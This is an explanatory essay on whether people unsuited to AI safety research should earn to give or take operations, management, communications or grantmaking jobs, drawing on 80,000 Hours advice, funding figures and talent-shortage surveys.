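# Earning to give as the fallback for people who do not fit AI safety research

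## What earning to give is, and what 80,000 Hours has said about it

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, for example by escaping human control. Its best-known jobs are in technical research on making such systems reliable, and in policy work that tries to influence what governments and AI companies do. Many people who worry about the problem are not suited to either. Some have no background in machine learning or government, some have tried research and found they are not good at it, and some have families and cannot risk their salaries.

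One common suggestion for someone who does not fit AI safety research is earning to give, which means taking a higher-paid job than they otherwise would in order to donate much of the extra income. The alternative is to look for another job in the field, in operations, management, communications, grantmaking or policy support.

Earning to give became famous through 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers and is named for the number of hours in a working life. The organisation is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which ways of helping others do the most good. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder, recalled in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that it all began with a talk at Oxford in 2010.

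### The definition and the basic terms

*Earning to give*, 80,000 Hours' main page on the subject, defines it as working in a job that pays more than the person would otherwise earn, and that they believe to be morally neutral or positive, and donating a large fraction of the extra earnings, typically 20 to 50% of their total salary. The donations go to organisations they think are highly effective, meaning ones that lack funds and work on big, neglected problems. 80,000 Hours cites earlier examples, including John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, who preached a version of the idea in the 18th century, and Friedrich Engels, who worked in textile management partly to support Karl Marx.

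The alternative to earning to give is direct work, meaning a job whose own output should help with the problem, whether or not the job is research. For example, an accountant at an AI safety organisation does direct work.

The choice between earning to give and direct work depends largely on personal fit, which is how well a particular person is likely to do in a particular job. 80,000 Hours suggests that someone who could donate $30,000 a year should ask an organisation they admire whether it would rather have the money or have them on the staff. The worse their fit for the direct job and the higher their earning potential, the more likely the organisation is to prefer the money.

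Replaceability is the idea that your impact in a job is the difference between what you do and what the next-best candidate would have done. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Another surgeon would probably have taken the job if she had turned it down, so the difference she makes is smaller than 100 lives. The argument tends to favour earning to give, because a charity can often find someone else for a post, whereas few people in well-paid jobs give away more than a few percent of their income. By 2015, though, 80,000 Hours put less weight on replaceability, because an employer who loses a skilled candidate often leaves the role empty. The choice between AI safety work and earning to give therefore depends a good deal on whether AI safety employers are short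 of suitable applicants.

Career capital means the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that widen a person's later options. A corporate job can build a lot of it, so someone may earn to give for some years and then move to direct work, as the software engineer Jeff Kaufman did in 2022.

### The early emphasis and the 2015 straw poll

When 80,000 Hours launched, it led with earning to give as a marketing strategy. In a July 2015 post for the organisation, co-founder William MacAskill wrote that staff had often illustrated their advice by comparing earning to give with charity work, and had not pushed back when journalists wanted to focus on it. The idea was simple, memorable and controversial, and the public came to treat it as the organisation's whole message. MacAskill regretted how he had presented it, and wrote that he had not appreciated how "sticky" it would be compared with the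 organisation's other ideas.

80,000 Hours held up Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as a positive example of earning to give until FTX collapsed in November 2022. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. In *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours describes featuring him as an error it deeply regrets.

MacAskill wrote his 2015 post to correct the record, and he polled his team for it. He asked what share of altruistically motivated graduates of a good university, if they would consider any career path, should at that time and on the margin aim to earn to give in the long term. The four answers were 15%, 20%, 10% and 15%. He called it just a straw poll and said it was not a definitive answer.

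He gave several reasons for the low numbers:

- Effective altruist organisations generally reported that they were more talent-constrained than funding-constrained, that is, held back more by a lack of suitable people than by a lack of money.
- Some people who earned to give could already each pay the salaries of several direct workers.
- Good Ventures, a foundation with several billion dollars, planned to spend most of it over the next 30 to 40 years, and would need skilled people to spend it well.
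- Important ideas seemed to find funding. Research on the responsible development of AI, an extreme niche a couple of years before, had by then attracted millions of dollars from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, a large funder.
- Many people enjoy a high-earning career and find few direct jobs enjoyable or practical. For them earning to give "can be a great option", which leaves those who are open to anything free to do something more neglected.

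The last reason limits how far the poll applies to a person who does not fit AI safety research. The team gave its figures for graduates with every path open to them. MacAskill was more favourable to earning to give for people with fewer workable options, but he gave no percentage for them. He also warned that the shortage of talent relative to money might be temporary, and named AI research as a small field that could come to absorb much more funding.

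### Wildeford's reply

A month later Peter Wildeford (2015), then called Peter Hurford, in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn to give…*, proposed a share closer to 50%, and perhaps as high as 80%, for the effective altruism movement as a whole. In his main argument, each direct worker creates room for D dollars of useful donations a year, and each person earning to give supplies G dollars. Every direct worker then needs D/G donors, so the share of people who should earn to give is D/(D + G).

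For D, Wildeford looked at two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation had two full-time staff and could use about $5 million more, or $2.5 million per worker. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to very poor people, had 25 staff and could use at least $1 million more, or $40,000 per worker. For G, he used survey figures ranging from an average gift of $9,500 a year to the $56,000 a year that earlier respondents expected to be giving within three years. He then added a simpler case in which donations only pay salaries and overheads.

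| Case | Useful donations per direct worker (D) | Yearly gift per donor (G) | Share who should earn to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation, low gifts | $2,500,000 | $9,500 | 99.6% |
| GiveDirectly, high gifts | $40,000 | $56,000 | 42% |
| Salaries and overheads only | $50,000 | $50,000 | 50% |

Wildeford put the share of donors in the GiveDirectly case at 29%, but his own ratio of one donor to 1.4 direct workers gives 42%, so the error understated his case. He also overstated it by calculating that if only 15% of people earned to give, each would have to donate over $330,000 a year to pay everyone else. Paying 85 people $50,000 each would take about $283,000 from each of 15 donors. That was still far more than donors in the surveys were giving, so his point holds.

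Todd replied in the comments that Wildeford's charities could absorb a lot of money because he had picked some of the most funding-constrained ones in existence. He added that biomedical researchers had told 80,000 Hours they would often trade around $1 million a year for a good colleague, which is more than most people could donate. Todd also thought the gift figures were far too low, since the surveys covered people at the very start of their careers, and the long-run figure might be ten times higher. This last objection is strong because the formula is very sensitive to the size of the gift. Raising the gift in the salaries-only case to $500,000 lowers the share from 50% to about 9%, below the straw poll's median.

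Two other commenters questioned the contrast between 15% and 50%. One pointed out that Wildeford counted anyone who earned $60,000 and gave 10%, while 80,000 Hours probably meant something more like earning $100,000 and giving half. Another, who recruited for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, doubted that lack of money and lack of talent are separate problems. The institute had more trouble finding mathematicians than raising funds, but with more money it could have run seminars, hired recruiters and offered a wider range of jobs.

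Wildeford's remarks on fit are more relevant to someone who has given up on research. He wrote that most people are not in the top 0.1% for drive and talent, and that a well-paid job is often much easier to get, keep and do than direct work. He acknowledged that this was a different question from the one 80,000 Hours had asked its staff. Neither percentage applies to AI safety in 2026, since both are based on the donors and charities of 2015. But the case for another donor still depends on how much money each direct worker can use and how much other donors already supply.

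### The position today

80,000 Hours first published its page on earning to give in September 2014 and lists a major update in March 2023. In the current version, the organisation says that earning to give is not "typically the best way to make an impact", but that many people should at least consider it. It says earning to give can be the top option, for example, for people who are an excellent fit for a high-earning path and have no equally great opportunity elsewhere, or for those who have failed to find a direct job in a high-impact area that suits their needs.

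In the current career guide, 80,000 Hours' *Which careers help the most people?* similarly describes earning to give as "mostly" a baseline, and as usually best for people who suit a high-earning career and are not a good fit for other impactful ones. This advice therefore doesn't particularly favour earning to give for someone who is a poor fit for research and also for finance or software.

80,000 Hours uses earning to give as a baseline for comparing careers. It asks readers to work out the most they could earn in a harmless job they would thrive in, how much of it they could donate, and how much good the money would do. They can then compare other options with the result. A baseline differs from a default, which a person follows without comparison unless something else turns up.

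Todd's new book, also called *80,000 Hours* and published in May 2026, still treats earning to give as secondary. On EconTalk's *Making Your 80,000 Hours Count* (2026), he explained the idea with the book's example of Fred Mulder. As a student, Mulder considered social work but concluded that he would be terrible at it. He became a dealer in Picasso prints and gave away roughly £10 million over the years.

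In an interview for 80,000 Hours the same month, Zershaaneh Qureshi asked Todd what he would say to people who do not think they are suited to any AI-related role. Todd first disputed the premise, saying that the work now goes well beyond technical research and that organisations report shortages in management, HR, accounting and communications as well as policy. He said some people move into such jobs within a few months, but conceded that many of the jobs are very competitive. People who get no offers, he said, can spend a year or two learning a useful skill in a start-up, government or another cause.

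He came to helping from one's existing job only after that, by donating, spreading ideas or building political support. He thinks money can do a lot in AI safety over the next few years, but that changing career does more. Donating from an existing job is also a looser idea than choosing a job for its pay, and he did not tell people who do not fit AI work to look for a higher salary in that answer.

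### The stronger version

Informal advice often goes further. In December 2025 the blogger Celeste, who writes as ceselder, argued that most people should earn to give unless they have good reason to think they would be exceptional at something else. In *A rapid response to Celeste re E2G*, Lydia Nottingham took this to mean that earning to give should be roughly the default for effective altruists who are neither geniuses nor saints. She disagreed, partly because she expects AI to replace an ordinary tech worker within about two to six years, before the donations add up to much. Celeste was not convinced this would happen soon, and replied that a diligent tech worker could fund careers in AI safety. Her original post had made a partial exception for AI safety, arguing that the field needs very good people and that money cannot simply fix this.

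In a comment on the same post, an employee of Giving What We Can, which runs a pledge to donate 10% of income, objected that effective altruists overestimate replaceability. The employee thought that some software developers would have done the employee's job much better but never applied, and that their extra donations do not make up for it.

Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, have reasoned similarly. A computer science student planned to earn to give through software because AI safety seemed to have too few openings and a tech salary might pay for several researchers. One reply suggested that the student also explore field-building and communications, which can take in more people. Another user, who had decided against direct work, advised people without elite credentials who hoped to change careers to consider earning to give and to treat a direct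 job as a long-term goal.

80,000 Hours may have left room for this kind of advice. An older Forum post, *Towards better EA career advice*, complained that the organisation's website had almost no concrete guidance on backup plans, although these ought to be easier to generalise about than rare top careers.

The two versions lead to different choices for someone like a capable project manager with no gift for research. On 80,000 Hours' advice, she would first try for direct jobs that use her skills, and earn to give if none suited her and she could do well in a high-paying career. On Celeste's rule, she would earn to give from the start unless she had reason to think she was exceptional. No published survey appears to measure how many people hear the advice in that stronger form, and a handful of posts and comments is too little evidence to tell.

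## The case for earning to give, and what new AI money does to it

Earning to give lets people turn almost any skill into work on a neglected problem. A dentist whose training is no use in AI safety can pay the salary of someone who is good at the work. 80,000 Hours describes a corporate lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour and volunteers for minimum-wage tasks at a charity. If she instead worked one more hour and donated the fee, the charity could pay 100 people to do those tasks. Donors can also change direction more easily than employees. They can send next year's money somewhere else, whereas someone who has spent ten years on one approach to AI safety has skills and colleagues tied to it.

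A high earner may be able to fund more than one person who suits the work better. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with Jeff Kaufman, who was a software engineer at Google. In a simplified table, he earns $250,000, donates $125,000 and lives on the rest, while the head of a nonprofit earns $65,000. His donation covers almost two such salaries. If the people he wanted to fund cost $150,000 each, his donation would not cover one. 80,000 Hours also warns that there may have been no good nonprofit leaders in need of money in the areas he cared about.

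Kaufman and his wife, Julia Wise, had donated about $2 million over 13 years by late 2022. That year he left Google for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which is developing wastewater monitoring to spot new pandemics early. The couple still donate, but much less, and they now expect most of their impact to come from their work.

The argument also applies to people who earn less than a Google salary. In 2016, a year after his straw poll, MacAskill explained earning to give through comparative advantage, which depends on how much of one thing a person gives up to do another. In his example, Jane could donate $100,000 a year or write eight research papers, and Joe could donate $50,000 or write three papers of the same quality. Joe is worse at both, but he should earn to give because he gives up only six papers for every $100,000 he donates, while Jane gives up eight. Many people who have tried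 research without success are in Joe's position, as long as their earning power is not equally weak.

MacAskill still thought that about 15% was the right share. He advised people with a strong advantage in earning, such as quantitative traders, to wait a year or two before switching to direct work, in case too many others switched at once.

He also thought it would be precarious for the effective altruism movement's own community-building to depend on one or a few donors, because they might stop giving and recipients might lose their impartiality. AI safety has since come close to this. In January 2025 Todd estimated that more than half of the field's philanthropic money came from one foundation, Good Ventures, which had recently stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks and many think tanks outside the United States. Small donors can keep such groups going, and can also release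 more money from a large funder that limits its share of a budget. If the funder will pay at most 80%, every dollar from someone else allows it to add four.

Some well-paid jobs do harm, and 80,000 Hours advises against taking them even if the donations seem to outweigh the damage. That still leaves plenty of careers, such as medicine, accounting and engineering. A donor's commitment may also fade, especially among colleagues who spend freely. 80,000 Hours recommends making a public pledge and spending time with other donors. It reports that many people have stuck to their plans over ten years, though this is its staff's impression rather than a measured rate.

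### A worked comparison

80,000 Hours suggests asking an employer whether it would rather have $30,000 a year or the person. That question leads to a simple calculation. The numbers here are illustrative.

- V is the yearly value, in today's donated dollars, that an employer puts on having this person instead of the runner-up.
- D is what the person would donate each year by earning to give.
- m is the worth of a marginal dollar, meaning the next dollar given, relative to today.
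- p is the chance of an offer, T is the number of years in the job, and c is the cost of applying, including time.

Someone with a job offer should take it if V is greater than mD. Before getting an offer, they have only a chance p of gaining V − mD a year for T years, so they should apply if p × T × (V − mD) is greater than c. Suppose V is $60,000, D is $30,000 and T is three years.

| Worth of a marginal dollar (m) | Chance of an offer (p) | Most that applying is worth |
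|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $4,500 |
| 0.5 | 5% | $6,750 |
| 0.5 | 1% | $1,350 |

For an applicant who values their time at $50 an hour, these sums justify 90, 135 and 27 hours of work on an application. Halving the value of money raises the value of applying by half, but cutting the chance of an offer from 5% to 1% removes four-fifths of it. For a modest donor, the odds of getting hired can therefore matter more than the state of AI safety funding.

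But a large donor who gives $125,000 a year, as Kaufman does in the table, should take the same job only if m is below 0.48.

The model leaves out donations from the direct job. If the person would still give $8,000 a year there, taking the job would reduce their donations by only $22,000, and applying in the first case is worth up to $5,700. The model also leaves out career capital, enjoyment, and what an applicant learns from trying. Employers may misjudge V, and few will answer the question frankly. V also has to be measured in today's dollars. As money becomes plentiful, employers will name a higher price for a good colleague, and combining that price with a lower m would count the same change twice.

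### Money spent and money pledged

How far m has fallen depends on how much other people give. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, donors gave about $9 million to AI safety work in 2017. In 2025, Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, gave over $400 million alone, and it plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and most of its money comes from Good Ventures.

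Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a lower figure for 2025 of $351 million, up from $168 million in 2024. That total covers technical safety, security and field-building (bringing people, training and coordination into the field), which may explain the difference. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed another $352 million.

Coefficient is already making these grants, but most of the money expected from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, has only been promised. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the flotation price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). But Anthropic's filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes,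 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

Canelakes separates the founders' pledge from a fund that Anthropic has endowed with 5% of its shares, and from stock that employees have pledged, which the company matches at up to three to one. The table uses the flotation price of $83 a share for all three.

| Pool | Approximate value | What stands between the pledge and the spending |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has announced no timetable for payments |
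| Employees' pledged shares and the company's match | $66 billion | Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days |
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | No legal force, and founders cannot sell some of their shares for up to a year |

The total for all causes is about $248 billion. It changes with the share price, which opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading and closed at $87.64 two sessions later. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which give donors immediate tax relief but set no deadline for passing the money to charities.

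The best-known projection was made before the flotation. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that AI companies' flotations would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). She counted the OpenAI Foundation as well as Anthropic's founders and employees, according to The Next Web. If these donors spent 10% a year, they would give $37 billion annually. 80,000 Hours gives her range as $37 billion to $100 billion. These figures also cover every cause, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety.

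The 10% annual giving rate is the weakest part of the projection. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a discussion from July 2026, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the rate "not a crazy assumption" but the total highly uncertain. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, said that wealthy people have tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year. At 1.5%, donations from the assets in Ransohoff's projection would be about $5.6 billion a year. Reich also said her figure might be too low, because donors who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have a strong reason to spend quickly.

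### Whether the next dollar is worth less

More funding makes a further donation less valuable if funders choose the best projects first. A common rule of thumb on the Effective Altruism Forum is that doubling the money in a cause may halve the value of the marginal dollar. This follows if total good grows with the logarithm of funding, so that each doubling adds the same amount of good. The value of the next dollar is then inversely proportional to total funding. If Coefficient were the only funder, its rise from $351 million to $1 billion would put m at about 0.35.

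The rule assumes that the list of possible projects stays the same. It implies that a dollar did less than a fortieth as much good in 2025 as in 2017, but that ignores the projects people have found since. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, addressed this in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025. He thought the case for donating in AI was getting stronger because there was more to do and the work was more tractable.

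Coefficient's technical safety team raised its grants from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, and Julian Hazell, who was a grantmaker there, reported that the impact per dollar stayed about the same. Under the logarithmic rule, it would have fallen by about 70%. The team had been short of staff to assess proposals, so good projects were still waiting. Giving Coefficient more money would have done little for those projects at the time, but a donor who found one and funded it directly could have done a lot.

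In 2026, however, Coefficient lowered its bar for grants. It had required each dollar to do at least 2,000 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year, and it cut this target to 1,000 times. A funder's bar is roughly the value of its last dollar, so the cut is close to direct evidence for an m of 0.5. The evidence is weaker for AI safety than for global health because, as 80,000 Hours notes, AI safety grantmakers rely more on judgement than on calculation. Still, 0.5 seems a fair guess for a dollar that goes to an organisation Coefficient already funds.

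The pledged money could lower the value of a marginal dollar further. Suppose 5% of it goes to AI safety, on top of the $1 billion Coefficient now gives each year. If the new donors each year spend 10% of Ransohoff's $370 billion, the field's funding nearly triples and the marginal dollar falls to about a third of its 2026 value. If they spend 1.5% a year, it falls only to about four-fifths.

### Giving early, and giving where large funders do not

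In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Kaufman (2025) favoured giving sooner. Writing in December 2025, he expected Anthropic's staff to have a lot to donate soon, and he considered dipping into his savings to give before they did. He imagined a charity that would receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could split it evenly between the two years or give it all now. Giving it all now would move $100,000 from next year's budget, where it would add only 1%, to this year's, where it would add 9%. Early money also helps an organisation grow, so that it can use the later money well.

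Kaufman acknowledged that Anthropic might fail or take years to go public, and that its employees might prefer other causes. One commenter gave a 30% chance that Anthropic would go public by the end of 2028, and it did so within a year. Another doubted that young people who become rich will give away as much as they once intended. This is still untested because many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

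The argument works best for people who already have savings. It is a poor reason to start a high-earning career, because someone who takes a finance job in 2027 will make most of her donations after Anthropic's staff can sell their shares. For her, the case for earning to give depends on whether she can fund projects that large funders cannot or will not support.

US law provides one such opening by capping donations to political candidates. In the 2026 elections, one person could give a candidate for Congress at most $7,000 across the primary and general elections. The same cap applied to billionaires, so a campaign needed many donors. The advantage is limited because wealthy people can spend any amount on independent advertising, and because only citizens and permanent residents may donate.

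Advocacy groups are another. Under US tax law, a 501(c)(3) charity may lobby only within limits, while a 501(c)(4) group may lobby freely but cannot offer donors a tax deduction. Anthropic matches its employees' gifts only to 501(c)(3) charities, and Good Ventures, as a private foundation, faces tight restrictions on paying for lobbying. Anthropic itself did give $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, according to Canelakes. But a watchdog that criticises AI companies may lose credibility if it takes their money, and small donors do not cause that problem.

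Donors can also fund projects that only a specialist can judge, such as work by a talented researcher without credentials. People who have already turned away from research are less suited to this, as they may be unable to tell a neglected idea from a bad one. 80,000 Hours warns that other funders sometimes pass over a proposal for good reasons. Local knowledge may be more useful to donors without research expertise. For example, one Canadian donor gave to AIGS Canada, a group that informs members of parliament about the risks of advanced AI. The group needed money urgently, was not a registered charity and did not want foreign funding, which could have undermined its influence on Canadian policy.

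Coefficient has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as its own marginal dollar in AI safety. In the worked comparison, the job and the donations are equally good when m is 2. If the estimate still holds after the growth of 2026, even a $30,000 donor who finds such projects does at least as much good as they would in the direct job, but one who gives to the best-known organisations probably does not.

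Karnofsky agreed that the field needs more donors. He said it was becoming "bad and awkward" for a few large funders to cover everything, partly because their reputations and ties to AI companies affect the groups they support. He was less sure who should earn to give. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that basically everyone who cannot get a direct role should seriously consider it, Karnofsky first answered "Maybe". He thought it depended on what counts as direct work. Many ordinary jobs now help, he said, including legal and business roles at AI companies, and some of these jobs also pay well enough for earning to give. He has a stake in that view, since his wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president, and he accepted that people can debate whether helping an AI company succeed is good. When Wiblin replied that most people could not get a job at Anthropic or a similar organisation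 at any given moment, Karnofsky called this "totally fair".

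## The case for operations, management, communications and policy support

An organisation with 20 AI safety researchers also needs people to pay them, recruit their colleagues, keep their projects on schedule and explain their findings. 80,000 Hours now recommends several of these careers to people who suit them. Aaron Gertler reports in 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (April 2026) that leaders across the field think many people in research and policy jobs should be doing field-building instead.

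### What the jobs involve

Operations staff run payroll, keep the budget, find offices, arrange visas, organise events and manage hiring rounds. 80,000 Hours' *Operations management in high-impact organisations*, an older review that draws largely on a 2017 survey, emphasises building systems most. For example, if colleagues keep asking for access to the same documents, a good operations manager changes how the organisation shares files. Junior staff do not need a background in operations if they are organised and learn quickly, but experience at a start-up with 10 to 100 employees helps.

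At a more senior level, a chief operating officer sets the management structure, pay policy and hiring process. A chief of staff works for one executive and takes over parts of that person's job, such as answering email, running a hiring round or drafting public statements. For these roles, 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* (July 2026) recommends people who have led operations while an organisation grew from a handful of staff to 30 or more, and who know AI safety well.

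Research managers support and direct researchers. At MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, they work alongside mentors who supervise the science. In *About my Job*, a MATS research manager in London describes meeting each trainee for about half an hour a week to review progress, question the plan and set goals. He spends roughly another hour per trainee commenting on drafts, helping with job and grant applications and sorting out practical problems. He had been a product manager in financial services for ten years, and writes that he can often help without a deep technical understanding of the work. A similar job advertised on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, at $100,000 to $145,000, included giving guidance on methodology and data analysis. The work may therefore suit someone who understands research but has not done well at producing it.

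Programme managers run conferences, workshops and fellowships, which in this field are usually training placements of a few months. They propose the project, decide what counts as success, recruit mentors and track what participants do afterwards. They need project management experience and enough knowledge of AI safety to judge what the field lacks.

Communications staff write for the public, pitch stories to journalists and work out how to present an organisation's research. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, advertised on the *Opportunities Board* for a head of communications at $175,000 a year. The person would lead a team of four with a $1 million budget and try to place stories in outlets such as the Financial Times. Writers and journalists are natural candidates for this work.

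Grantmakers decide which projects a funder should support. They read proposals, question applicants and people who have worked with them, and write a recommendation for senior colleagues. Many also think up projects and look for someone to run them. 80,000 Hours recommends that candidates have experience in AI safety or a related subject such as cybersecurity, and that they be good at judging people, as a recruiter or venture capitalist might be.

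Think tanks and advocacy groups also need operations and communications staff, as well as people who can write briefings and build relationships with officials. Late in 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who wanted governance hires to know how Congress and government agencies work, which people mostly learn by working there. 80,000 Hours concluded from a survey of 38 leaders of AI organisations that one to three years of policy experience is plenty (*Survey results*, 2025). Location can be a bigger obstacle. Zurek (2026) points out in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of published work on hiring in the field, that many of these jobs are in Washington or Brussels, and that some government posts require a particular citizenship.

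### How one hire can multiply other people's work

Suppose an operations lead takes over chores that used up 10% of 20 researchers' time. This frees two researcher-years of work a year. But the organisation would otherwise have hired someone else. If the runner-up would have freed 8% of the researchers' time, or 1.6 researcher-years, hiring the better candidate adds only 0.4 researcher-years.

To compare this with a donation, suppose that a researcher and the operations lead each cost $150,000 a year in pay and overheads.

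| What happens without this hire | Researcher-years the hire adds | Yearly value of the hire |
|---|---|---|
| The runner-up frees 8% | 0.4 | $60,000 |
| The runner-up frees 6% | 0.8 | $120,000 |
| The post stays empty | 2.0 | $150,000, after the lead's own cost |

A runner-up who would free less than 5% costs more than they add, so the organisation is better off leaving the post empty. Someone who could donate $125,000 a year, as Kaufman did in the earlier example, does more good by donating if the runner-up would free 8%, but more good in the job if the post would otherwise stay empty. Their choice therefore depends on whether good candidates are scarce. Someone who could give $30,000 does more good in the job in all three cases, provided they can get hired.

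The 10% is an assumption. 80,000 Hours credits the operations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with letting researchers spend more than 95% of their working time on research, but it doesn't say what the share would have been without that team. An hour freed for research may also be worth less than an average research hour, since busy researchers tend to drop their least useful work first.

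Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* asked 25 people at a meeting of effective altruism organisations how much money would make up for hiring their second choice instead of their first in a typical hiring round. The average answer was about $89,000 for a junior hire and $455,000 for a senior one. To leave the post empty, they would have wanted about $272,000 for a junior role and $1.45 million for a senior one.

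The question did not say how long the person would stay. Over three years, $89,000 comes to about $30,000 a year, half the figure in the table's first row, and $455,000 comes to about $150,000 a year. Some respondents found the questions hard to understand, and a few very high answers can raise an average. The figures also cover every kind of job at organisations working on many causes. They still suggest that the case for direct work is much stronger for senior staff than for junior staff.

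Field-builders increase the amount of AI safety work by bringing more people into the field. Gertler's example is BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses with a team of seven. It has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. He calculates that if the courses made each of those nearly 1,000 people about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for nearly 100 careers, or about 14 for each member of staff. But he chose the 10% for illustration. At 1%, the total would be about ten careers, or fewer than two for each member of staff. To estimate their own impact, a job applicant would also have to subtract what the runner-up would have achieved in the role.

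People in these jobs can also multiply the effects of a bad project. Probably Good, another careers adviser, says choosing the right organisation may matter even more in communications than in other careers. Gertler accepts that field-builders can steer people towards harmful work or discourage capable people. He adds that some critics think AI safety has so far done more harm than good, for example by speeding up AI progress.

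### Pay, promotion and later options

80,000 Hours says that people can rise quickly in these careers because the organisations are growing and have few experienced managers. Its reviews also list drawbacks. People outside AI safety may not value experience helping to run a fellowship, so a field-builder who leaves the field has weaker credentials than a published researcher or a Senate aide. The median field-building job pays less than the median technical job. Senior managers at small organisations sometimes have to do routine administration. Grantmakers must turn down people whose jobs depend on the money, and they can't publish much of their work.

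The weaker career capital is a particular problem for someone who may later want to earn to give. That person could start in a well-paid job at a growing company and donate in the meantime. 80,000 Hours regards that experience as some of the best preparation for senior operations work. According to the older operations review, though, people who join the field directly tend to advance faster within it, because they learn how its organisations work and make contacts there.

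### The evidence of a shortage

Malo Bourgon, who now runs MIRI, said in the older operations review that some people conclude they should earn to give because they cannot do research or policy work, and that they see operations as "very replaceable and a little bit second-tier". He thought this was very wrong, since people who are good at operations often don't realise how few others are good at it.

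In January 2026, 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* reported the view of Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, that technical AI safety was short of research managers, executives, founders, communicators and support staff. Research managers are hard to find partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves. In the survey of 38 leaders, 80,000 Hours found that organisations had trouble hiring chiefs of staff and people with policy experience, though its summary does not say how many respondents named each. 80,000 Hours also says that in two surveys, one its own and one by a grantmaker, employers struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts.

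The field-building organisations Kairos and Constellation made a broader claim in April 2026 in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*. They drew on two years of running training programmes, their own hiring and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. They expected more than 20 research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and about seven fellowships for other roles to train around 300.

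This imbalance doesn't prove a shortage. The same organisations estimate that a few thousand people do AI safety research and a few hundred do other work, so the fellowships train people in roughly the proportions in which the field employs them. The organisations also say that research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants, whereas other posts often attract five or fewer, which is stronger evidence of a shortage.

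One explanation is that the training programmes select too narrowly. Someone who just misses a place on a research fellowship might be outstanding at advocacy or running an organisation, but has few programmes to enter instead. Zurek suspects that many leaders of AI safety nonprofits are current or former researchers, whose best skill may not be management. Choosing them may still make sense, because it is probably easier to teach a researcher to manage people than to teach a manager enough about the research to set priorities. That argument is much stronger for research directors than for event organisers.

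Rethink Priorities' 25 respondents also rated how valuable it would be to recruit people with various skills over the next five years. Leadership and strategy averaged 6.8 out of 7. Management, policy expertise and media skills were also near the top, while many technical skills scored lower. But respondents were rating the needs of effective altruism as a whole. The organisers had also chosen attendees with a focus on branding and funding, which may have favoured media skills.

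The MATS interviews found that the main bottleneck for technical organisations was a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones, but interviewees also expected growing demand for people who manage projects and help others do research. AI safety may therefore be short of both researchers and managers, and a person who doesn't fit research can help only with the shortage of managers.

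### Few applicants, or few who meet the bar

Kairos and Constellation report that non-research jobs can attract hundreds of applications but five or fewer qualified applicants. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. Almost any competent person can help by applying for a job that has too few applicants, but if the shortage is of qualified applicants, however severe, an unqualified person's application will just be rejected.

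The shortage also varies by type of work. Kairos and Constellation think that experienced professionals from outside AI safety are usually good enough for finance, legal and human resources posts. They find it much harder to fill posts in programme management or recruitment, where people need to know the field. An accountant may therefore qualify more easily, but the next-best candidate is also likely to be good, so donating becomes a relatively more attractive option for the accountant.

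Employers may also be looking in too few places. Zurek wrote that there were almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community. Two readers disagreed, and one pointed to environmental, labour and health movements that have organised people for decades. Zurek replied that such people exist but are hard for employers to find.

Most of these reports come from organisations with an interest in the conclusion. Kairos and Constellation used the same post to announce a training programme for generalists. MATS trains researchers and employs research managers, while 80,000 Hours advises people who want such jobs and gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Zurek warns that her review relies heavily on Kidd, MATS and Coefficient's grantmakers. These people also see more hiring than almost anyone else, so their interests are a reason to look for other evidence, but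 not to dismiss what they say.

### Grantmaking

Hazell, the former Coefficient grantmaker, estimated in a post that Zurek cites that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do AI safety grantmaking. If they direct $1 billion in 2026, each would handle about $17 million to $33 million on average, which helps explain the backlog of good, unfunded proposals he saw at Coefficient.

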